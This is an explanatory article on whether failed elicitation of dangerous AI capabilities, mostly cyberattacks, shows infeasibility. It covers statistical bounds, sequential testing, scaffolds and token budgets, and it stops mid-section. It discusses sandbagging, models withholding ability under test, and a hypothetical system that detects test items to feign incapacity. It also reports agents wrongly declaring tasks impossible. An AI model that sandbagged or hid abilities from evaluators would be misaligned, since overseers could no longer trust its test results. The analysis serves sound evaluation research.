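# Whether failing to elicit a dangerous capability shows that it is infeasible

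## What a failed attempt at elicitation can mean

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether to release a system and which safeguards to add. A system may not perform its best on the first request, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance with better instructions, tools, more computing time or further training, which they call elicitation. When elicitation fails, as it often does, some people conclude that the system is incapable of the act, while others conclude that somebody will succeed later by trying harder or using better methods.

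In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The other range, Cooling Tower, imitates operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model "could not complete" this range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

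AISI qualified its April statement that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. The model had got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI had also limited the amount of text the model could process, and performance on the ranges was still rising at that limit. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether the April statement was mistaken depends on whether "could not" referred only to the version and text limit AISI had tested, or also to other versions and higher limits.

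### The parts of a test

A language model is a program that takes in a prompt, the text someone gives it, and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model's output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward.

A model by itself only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold (or harness), which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back as text, and repeats. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

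Evaluators can also change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A little notation keeps these parts separate. Write S(M, E, B) for the score of model M under elicitation method E with budget B. M is the set of weights at the time of the test. E takes in the prompt, the scaffold, the tools and any fine-tuning. B takes in tokens, the number of attempts, staff time and the cost of any training. Let T be the danger threshold, the score at which evaluators would start to treat the system as dangerous. If an evaluator tries one method E₀ with one budget B₀, a negative result is the statement

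S(M, E₀, B₀) < T.

An infeasibility claim is much larger:

S(M, E, B) < T for every method E in a named class, and every budget B up to a named maximum.

A negative result tests only one combination of method and budget in the region that the infeasibility claim covers. Finding any combination in that region that raises the score to T would refute the claim. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score at the tested point and the highest score anywhere in the region, and the test measures only the first of these scores.

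A successful attempt at elicitation establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failed attempt does not establish an upper bound unless there are other grounds for thinking that untried methods would also fail. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) note that prompting and fine-tuning often reveal new capabilities, but evaluators cannot use them to establish rigorously that a model lacks one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, likewise describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

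### Why "infeasible" needs a class and a budget

The word "infeasible" is useless if it covers every possible method or only the one already tried. If the methods and budget are unlimited, nothing is infeasible. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of writing any particular text of 1,000 tokens, so with unlimited attempts it will eventually write a working attack program. Nothing is infeasible, either, if the evaluator may put the full solution in the prompt, since the model then only has to copy it. If the claim covers only the method and budget already tried, it merely repeats the negative result. Any claim worth arguing about falls between these extremes, and the person making it should state which methods and what budget it covers.

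AISI's work on time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need, has a good example of a fully stated claim. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's own testing setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its test suite. AISI chose the low token cap so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do. A footnote gives an example involving the six tasks in the suite that AISI estimated at more than eight hours of expert work. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but did not always solve the sixth. With the cap removed, the same model solved the sixth every time as well, so the claim that it could not do this task reliably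 was true only under the cap.

Most published claims include less detail than this. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, a claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

What a failed attempt shows also depends on whose efforts matter. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research considers a red team (a group that plays the attacker during a test) of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably has more people and skill than all the lone terrorists it stands in for, so its failure is evidence about what they could manage. But it is not more competent than the whole community of people who use and modify openly available models. Redwood Research also doubts that a developer could ever assemble a team that stands in for all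 of machine-learning research.

### Rival definitions of having a capability

Even with class and budget fixed, people disagree about what it takes to "have" a capability. Much of the disagreement is over how often the model must succeed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, separates accuracy, the chance of success in a single attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

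1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a model with p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt, about 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred.

Whether such a model has the capability depends on the threshold used, even when the weights, task and success rate are the same. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* places a question within a model's range if the success rate p exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001, so the model has the capability at the lower setting. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), on a closely related subject, puts tasks with a success rate below about 0.023 in a "null set" of things the model effectively cannot do, which would include this task.

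The appropriate threshold depends on the harm. An attacker who can retry in private needs only one success, but one who would be exposed by the first failure needs a high success rate. AISI uses both low and high thresholds. It counts a cyber range as solved after 3 successes in 10, but requires 80% for its time horizons. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports both a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share that it solves on every attempt. In its worked example, a model that used to solve nine out of ten tasks on every attempt now solves those nine only on some attempts, so the floor falls from 90% to 0% while the ceiling stays at 90%. An evaluator who looked only at the floor would report that the model had lost the capability.

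Other researchers define capability by what happens inside the model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) defines a model as having a capability over some range of inputs if a simple linear calculation on the numbers in one of its intermediate layers gives the right answer, whatever the model outputs. Anwar and colleagues discuss a similar view, on which a model can add if any circuit within it can perform addition, even one that is never active in ordinary use. They also discuss two alternatives. One defines a capability as a match between the model's behaviour and some target function over a stated set of inputs. The other defines it as a statistical factor that explains why some models do better than others across many tests, much as psychologists infer mental abilities from test scores. On the internal view, a model can have a capability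 even if it fails every test that anyone has run. That could make this view attractive for predicting what fine-tuning might bring out, though Anwar and colleagues warn that technical problems make it hard to apply.

Anwar and colleagues also raise a difficulty for treating capability as a fact about the model alone. Suppose a model that can add but not multiply is given a prompt that fully explains how to multiply by repeated addition, and it then multiplies correctly. They regard it as an open question whether the prompt revealed a capability the model already had or gave it a new one.

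Judging risk doesn't require separating the model's contribution from the method's, because harm comes from what they achieve together. Here, a capability means what a system can achieve on a kind of task, given a stated method of use and a stated budget.

### Four readings of a failure

Suppose, then, that S(M, E₀, B₀) has come out below T. At least four different states of the world could have produced that result.

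The task may be impossible, meaning that no method in the class would reach the threshold with any system. For example, no attacker, human or machine, could break into a network with no exploitable weakness. The May result ruled this out for Cooling Tower, because a system did get through.

The model may be incapable, meaning that other systems could do the task but no method in the class would get these weights to do it within the budget. People usually mean this when they say that a model "can't" do something.

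A failed attempt may also mean that the test was insufficient, and that the same model would have reached the threshold with a different prompt, a better scaffold, a larger budget or some fine-tuning. This can be hard to notice because a model may not use all of the budget it is given. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two openly available models on a set of software-security tasks, with up to 2,000 turns for each task. In more than nine runs out of ten, the model stopped before the turns ran out, sometimes after declaring further progress infeasible. In separate runs, the scaffold asked for more work after each stop and condensed the history whenever it grew too long. One model then averaged 4.90 verified milestones out of 16 instead of 3.07, and the other averaged 5.39 instead of 3.02, although the gains shrank as the runs went on.

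In those longer runs, the models sometimes wrote in their progress summaries that a milestone was impossible. In the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, one model later reached the milestone in the same run 10.6% of the time, and the other 13.7%. The researchers then told the models to write that they had not yet found a way, rather than that the milestone was impossible.

Finally, the model may have withheld its ability, for any of several reasons. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the scores. A model may also misunderstand what the evaluator wants. Anwar and colleagues distinguish this from inability and note that standard test scores don't show which of the two caused a failure. Redwood Research adds that a model trained on human writing may imitate what a person would say when given the task, instead of working out how best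 to do it. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In the notation, withheld ability is a special case of an insufficient test, since some other method, such as training the refusals away, would raise the score. It needs separate treatment because adding tokens, the obvious remedy when a test's budget was too small, may only produce more refusals or concealment if the model is refusing or hiding its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly predicts that if concealment persists despite elicitation, a larger budget for the model under test should not make detection more likely, but a larger budget for the evaluator can.

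### Later success from the same weights, and success from a newer model

The four readings concern one fixed M. When people call a failure "only temporary", they often mean that a stronger model arrived later. This is what happened with Cooling Tower. AISI credited its stronger results in May to a newer checkpoint (a set of weights saved at a different stage of development) and remarked that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of capability as much as a new release does. Anthropic had kept the product's name, but the weights were different. The May success therefore doesn't show whether the April weights could have completed Cooling Tower with a better scaffold or a billion tokens.

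Delay here means that evaluators fail to elicit a capability from a model, and somebody later elicits it from the same model with better methods or a larger budget. GPT-5.5's sixth long task is a small example. Whether the capability is elicited from the same model or a new one matters in practice, because a developer can test again before releasing a new model but can't recall old weights that it has published or somebody has stolen. Every later improvement in scaffolds or fine-tuning can be applied to those weights.

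Fine-tuning blurs the boundary between eliciting a capability from M and creating a new model, since it too produces new weights. The convention here is to treat any training that starts from M as part of the method and count it against the budget. Followed strictly, this means that if Anthropic made the May checkpoint by training the April one further, a class of methods wide enough to include the developer's own training runs already contained a way for the April model to succeed, though a class limited to training an outsider could do might not have. Anyone who claims infeasibility therefore has to state how much training the claim allows for.

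### The two arguments

The two opposed inferences can both be correct. For example, perhaps no method now public will get this model through the range on 100 million tokens, but some method invented by 2030 will. The inferences conflict only when they concern the same class of methods, the same budget and the same model.

1. The test was sensitive: had the capability been there, the test would very probably have found it.
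2. The methods tried represent those that others will use.
3. The model did its best.
4. Therefore the capability is absent.

An evaluation's sensitivity depends on the task as well as the statistics. Evaluators seldom test the harm directly. In Redwood Research's account, they first specify a measure of risk, then construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicit the best performance they can on the proxy, and extrapolate to the original measure. A proxy can fail to test the skill in question. In April, the model attempting Cooling Tower got stuck in the office network, so the test didn't show what it could do to the industrial equipment.

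The premise about representative methods depends on how the evaluators' labour and skill compare with those of the people they stand in for. It can also become outdated. Redwood Research limits its analysis to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and proposes that developers rerun their evaluations as scaffolds and training methods advance.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that any safety case based only on behaviour must assume the model is doing its best, because a model with an ability can behave exactly like a model without it.

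A sensitive test with representative methods rules out insufficient testing as the reason for the failure, and full effort by the model rules out withheld ability. The only remaining explanations are that the task is impossible or that the model can't do it. In either case, nobody will get the capability from these weights by a method in the class.

The argument for delay starts from the same failure.

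1. Effort continues: people go on trying to get this model to do this task.
2. Methods improve in the way this task needs.
3. Nothing in the model or the world blocks success.
4. Therefore the failure is temporary.

The premise about effort is a prediction about whether anyone will have the weights, a motive and the money in the years after the test. The premise about methods is narrower than the observation that AI is advancing, because an advance may help with some tasks and not others. Larger token budgets, for example, help when the model makes slow but steady progress on a task, but do little when it lacks a fact that it can't work out by generating more text. Redwood Research describes the general worry that scaffolds and training methods applied after release might improve radically, which would make openly available models much more dangerous with no change to the original models.

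To assume that nothing blocks success is to assume that the task is possible and the model is capable of it. A limit on what the model's weights can compute, or can learn from further training, might block success. So might something outside the model, such as a physical process that takes months however good the instructions are, or a target that never exposes the necessary information.

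## How much evidence a series of failures carries

Inferring infeasibility from failure assumes that the test was sensitive, and sensitivity depends partly on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in two hundred attempts will usually fail all of the first ten, and more often than not all of the first hundred.

### The upper limit after zero successes

Suppose evaluators make n attempts and every one fails. If each attempt has the same unknown probability p of success, and no attempt affects another, the probability of n failures in a row is

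(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken run of failures would be. By convention, statisticians exclude any value of p that would have produced the run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of the equation gives a quick estimate. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Ten failures exclude only success rates above 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), and 300 failures exclude rates above about 1%. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure for false alarms in a detector of machine-written text.

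Ten attempts is a common size for expensive tests, such as AISI's tests on the cyber ranges. A model that completes a range in one attempt out of ten on average would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

The "95%" describes how often the procedure works, not the probability that this model's success rate lies below the limit. Evaluators who followed the procedure in many separate tests would set the limit too low in at most 5% of them. *Two Conformal Constructions* also warns against reading the limit as a forecast that the next attempts will fail.

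That warning matters because other people may try far more often than the evaluators did. The table shows, for several true success rates, the chance that every attempt in a series fails and the chance that someone who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once.

| True success rate | All of 10 attempts fail | All of 300 fail | All of 3,000 fail | At least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
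| 1% | 90% | 5% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 22% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 74% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 97% | 74% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, evaluators who make 300 attempts have about a 22% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The same formula shows how much larger than the attack a test would have to be. If the true rate sits exactly at the upper limit left by n failures, someone who makes N attempts succeeds at least once with probability

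1 − 0.05^(N/n).

When N equals n, this is 95%. So evaluators could fail on every attempt even if the success rate were high enough that an attacker making the same number of attempts would very probably succeed at least once. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, the evaluators need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that is about 58,000 attempts, or nearly six trillion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody is likely to run a test that large on a cyber range, though it may be affordable for short questions.

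### Counting failures at separate milestones

Complete successes at a long task are rare, so evaluators sometimes divide it into milestones and start the model from a prepared position before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a record of only failures in these tests implies about a campaign of many attempts. The answer depends on what the attacker loses by failing.

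In one example, a task has four milestones, and the model has failed ten times at each. The evaluators want to be 97.5% confident that the model's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results support that claim for campaigns of up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, they support the claim only for campaigns of up to 10 attempts.

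Forty failures spread evenly across four milestones are still consistent with a success rate of about 9% at each. At that rate, a model that has to start again after each failure would pass all four in a row about once in 17,000 tries, while a model that keeps its progress can retry each milestone until it passes. For a small success rate p and a large number of attempts B, the chance of completing the task is approximately Bp⁴ with a full reset and (Bp)⁴/24 with none, so without resets it grows with the fourth power of the number of attempts. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network between attempts is closer to the case without resets.

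All of these figures depend on the assumption that the model does no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this assumption.

### Whether published tests were large enough

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) treats a claim of inability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a threshold p₀, the success rate at which they would start to worry. They assume that the model's rate is at least p₀ and reject that assumption only if the results would be improbable under it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent.

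A test of this kind can mistakenly clear a dangerous model, which the 5% convention is meant to prevent, or fail to clear a harmless one. Statistical power is the probability that the test clears a harmless model. With a threshold of 1% and fewer than 299 attempts, the power is zero, because even an unbroken run of failures can't exclude a rate of 1%. With 300 attempts, a model passes only if every attempt fails, so a model whose true rate is 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing. With 473 attempts, the evaluators can allow one success, and the same model has a 92% chance of passing.

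Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Even if every attempt failed as reported, the evaluations were too small to support those claims.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight public safety test suites to detect a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100, and reaching 80% would have required about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models compared. Setting an upper limit on one model's rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 needed to exclude a rate of 1%, but none is large enough to exclude 0.1%. Kaur assumed the harm rates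 rather than measuring them, and the suites have different purposes (one tests for excessive refusal), so the figures describe the suites' size and not their quality.

Evaluators can save some effort by not fixing the number of attempts in advance. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains the standard method, which is to check the results one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Suppose a success rate of 1% would be dangerous and 0.1% harmless. Each failure is about 1.009 times as likely at the harmless rate, and each success is ten times as likely at the dangerous rate. Evaluators keep a running ratio, multiplying by 1.009 for each failure and dividing by ten for each success, and stop when it favours either rate by 19 to 1. This holds both kinds of error to about 5%.

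A sequential test stops after 326 attempts if the model never succeeds, and needs a little over 400 on average if the model succeeds at the harmless rate. A fixed-size test that keeps both error rates within 5% needs 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends sequential tests for AI evaluation in general, because ranking models and checking them during development need different amounts of data.

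A fixed-size test loses its stated error rate if evaluators stop when they like the result. Suppose they dismiss any batch of 299 attempts that contains a success as a fluke and run another, up to ten batches in total. A model with a 1% success rate would then produce a batch with no successes about 40% of the time, compared with 5% if they ran only one batch.

Testing many capabilities at once creates a similar problem. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger threshold for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, while the Simes correction ranks the results by strength and applies an easier standard to the weaker ones. Neither need add a very large number of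 trials. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which concerns search systems, shows that with the Bonferroni method the number of trials per claim grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, each test needs 528 failures, compared with 299 for a single test.

### From a failed test to a probability

None of these limits gives the probability that the model has the capability. To get one, evaluators need two more numbers. The prior is how probable they thought the capability was before the test, perhaps because similar models had it or because this one had managed easier versions of the task. The sensitivity, s, is the probability that the test finds the capability when it is there. If a model without the capability always fails, Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of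 evidence, gives

odds after the failure = odds before × (1 − s).

If the prior probability that a model has the capability is 30%, and the test has a sensitivity of 60%, then out of 100 such models, 30 have the capability and the test misses 12 of them. The test also finds nothing in the 70 models without it. Capable models therefore account for 12 of the 82 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that the capability is present from 30% to about 15%. With a sensitivity of 95%, the test misses 1.5 of the 30 on average, and a failure lowers the probability to about 2%.

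Two people who agree on everything about the test can still disagree about whether the model has the capability, because they started with different priors. Someone who began 80% confident that it does would still be about 62% confident after the less sensitive test failed to elicit it. The prior matters less as the sensitivity rises, but evaluators rarely know the sensitivity. To measure it, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which evaluators run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability and count how often the procedure succeeds. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Researchers have estimated this rate by training models to hide a capability and measuring how often others recover it.

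The calculation also assumes that an incapable model never passes. Some do pass, through luck or a grader's mistake, which makes a failure weaker evidence. In an example from Kaur with invented rates, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Failures can therefore be weak evidence of safety even when the attackers usually succeed against dangerous models.

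How certain a developer needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to 100. With a prior of 30%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 98%, so even the 95% test would not be good enough.

Sensitivity also depends on how "the capability" is defined. Kaur argues that failures in a passive test, however many, are almost no evidence against the hypothesis that a model could produce a harmful output under at least one possible procedure. The formula predicts this, because a test limited to known methods has a sensitivity close to zero for so broad a hypothesis. A failure can give real support only to a claim about specified methods and a specified budget.

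### Repeating the same method

Repeating a weak test would provide strong evidence if the runs were independent. Five such runs, each with a sensitivity of 60%, would all miss a capable model about 1% of the time, so five failures would lower the probability in the example from 30% to 0.4%.

But the runs aren't independent if they fail for a common reason, for example because the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, or because the model refuses whenever the instructions contain a certain phrase. Suppose that, when the capability is present, there is a 30% chance that this method can never elicit it, and that otherwise each run has an 86% chance of eliciting it. One run then has a sensitivity of 60%, as before. The probability that the model has the capability is about 11% after five failed runs, and still about 11% after five thousand. If a second method also has a sensitivity of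 60% but fails for unrelated reasons, one failed run of each method would lower the probability to about 6%.

Evaluators with money for more attempts should usually spend some of it on a different approach. A second team won't help much if it uses the same scaffold, prompts and grader. Longer runs differ from extra attempts because a larger token budget changes the method's chance of success, not just the number of tries.

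Correlation also affects the upper limit after zero successes, which holds only for independent attempts. *Two Conformal Constructions* mentions shared authorship and prompts of common descent as ways to break this assumption. Kaur uses a correction from survey research, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number. For example, 300 attempts made up of 25 at each of 12 tasks, with a correlation of 0.1, are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to over 3%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation, and that a proper analysis should model the correlation directly.

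Counting attempts takes even more care when each message builds on the last. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each to the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt. To make a second, the evaluators have to start over with a different operator or random seed. Counting each message as an attempt would overstate the evidence by a factor of a hundred.

Developers' reports don't always make clear whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts the problem appeared in about half of the samples. Readers can work out the rate per prompt from the published numbers, but not the rate per response, which is what a user would encounter.

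Correlation can also make the milestone method badly misleading. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imagine a campaign in which the model passes every milestone if a hidden condition holds, which happens with probability r, and passes none otherwise. Evaluators who tested two milestones separately, each in a fresh campaign, would measure a success rate of r for both and might multiply them to get r². The true chance of passing both is r, so if r is 1%, the real risk is a hundred times the estimate.

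### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

A failure to elicit a capability lowers the probability that the model has it whenever the test's sensitivity, s, is above zero. The drop can be small, and a test with a sensitivity of 10% would take the probability only from 30% to 28%. People often answer a reassuring test result with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but this is correct only when s is zero, because nobody has looked or the search couldn't have found anything. The odds then stay where they were.

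Kaur's figures show that the same clean result provides much less evidence about rarer harms, the ones for which people most want reassurance. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test suite. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter.

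Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, and puts its weight at 1.4 times as much for 520 prompts and a rate of 1%. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because one would expect about five harmful answers at that rate, so a single one also favours the lower rate. Both results are evidence of safety, and the clean one is just stronger evidence.

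### A system that fails only on the test

A system with a dangerous capability might compare each input with the evaluators' test set before answering. If it finds a match, it answers as an incapable system would, and otherwise it answers as well as it can. However many items the evaluators draw from the test set, the results will be exactly what an incapable system would have produced. The test's sensitivity to such a system is zero, so the failures don't change how probable such a system is relative to an incapable one. The upper limit on its success rate is still correct, but only for items from the test set.

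Evaluators can rule out this exact system by writing new test items after the developer has fixed the weights, since the system can't hold a list of inputs that didn't exist yet. New items don't rule out a system that recognises tests by their style. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies the more general case of a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs with some feature that is rare in testing and common in use. The feature needn't have anything to do with deception. One example is a self-driving car tested on almost no snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

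If the feature appears in a share ε of test inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in m random tests is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is zero, no number of tests is enough. The arithmetic is the same as for rare successes, so when ε is 0.1%, evaluators need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the feature. With fewer tests, safe and unsafe models will often produce identical results, and Srivastava proves that no analysis of those results can then reliably estimate the risk in use.

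Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. Srivastava considers a case where dangerous inputs are scattered as if at random, so each new query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. Real weaknesses may well leave clues that a skilled attacker can follow. The proof limits what sampling can guarantee without further assumptions, but it doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way.

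Using test results to predict what a model can do in the world requires an assumption connecting the two, and that assumption can be reasonable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that a model which answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski find conditions under which a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks.

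Kaur tried to measure the distance for two well-known sets of harmful prompts by comparing them with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. By one measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the messages. But the messages came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be much more similar to what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

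More samples from the same test can't support the missing assumption. That evidence has to come from another source, such as new kinds of tasks, an examination of the model's internal workings, or further training that would reveal a concealed ability.

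## Better tools and larger budgets around the same model

Evaluators learn more from a second test if they change the scaffold or the token budget and keep the weights the same. If the score jumps, the first test was insufficient, because the same weights reached the higher score. If the score barely changes, the model is more likely to lack the capability, at least with the methods tried.

### A different scaffold

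An early case involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024. In its buffer-overflow tasks, a model must push a program outside its normal behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo originally scored about 5% on them. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, then ran the tasks with a scaffold called Naptime. The model scored 100% when a task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. According to SC Magazine's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, Naptime gave models more freedom to reason and encouraged them to write long explanations of their decisions.

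Some of the improvement came from the extra attempts, but they can't easily account for all of it. A model with a 5% chance of solving any given task on each attempt would need about 59 attempts per task to solve 95% of the tasks. The case counts as delay in the strict sense only if OpenAI, which hosts the model and can update it, did not change the weights between the two tests.

The best score on a second group of tasks, advanced memory corruption, rose from 24% to 76%. SC Magazine reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got the best score on these, so the improvement may partly reflect a change of model. Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact. Meta's 5% was far too low as an upper bound on the test score, but the new score didn't establish that the model could do much against real software.

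The best scaffold for ranking models may be a poor one for measuring how much a single model can do. To rank models fairly, evaluators can run them all with the same plain scaffold. Suppose one model scores 60% with that scaffold and 95% with one built around its strengths. The 60% score is the right one for the ranking, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model can't reach 90%.

Gains from different improvements are hard to compare, because researchers usually measure them on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure. They reviewed "post-training enhancements" of five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting among several solutions, and ways of generating data. For each enhancement they asked how much more computing power a developer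 would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, and P′(C) is its score with the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is the number g that satisfies

P(gC) = P′(C).

Most of the enhancements surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. They were cheap to develop, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so these figures cover more than tools and prompts.

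An evaluator can use the measure to estimate how wide a safety margin should be. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement equivalent to five times the compute then adds about 7 points, and one equivalent to twenty times adds about 13. A model that tested 10 points below the danger threshold would stay under it with the first enhancement and cross it with the second. Multiplying the gains from several enhancements would be a mistake, because two of them may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues also found that different enhancements help with different tasks, so the average gain on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to the gain on a particular dangerous task.

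### A larger token budget

Giving a model more tokens used to make little difference on hard security tasks, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped making progress early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reported that this had changed with the models released around November 2025. These models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI had raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular had raised its limit to 1,000 turns.

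A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also included existing AISI results for some of these models and six others on two cyber benchmarks. One was the corporate network range, The Last Ones, and the other was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

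Every model on the five main benchmarks used the same plain scaffold and made five separate attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. When an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, it was told whether the answer was correct (or its score, on a medical benchmark) in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. An attempt also ended if a second model judged that at least three consecutive answers meant the same thing.

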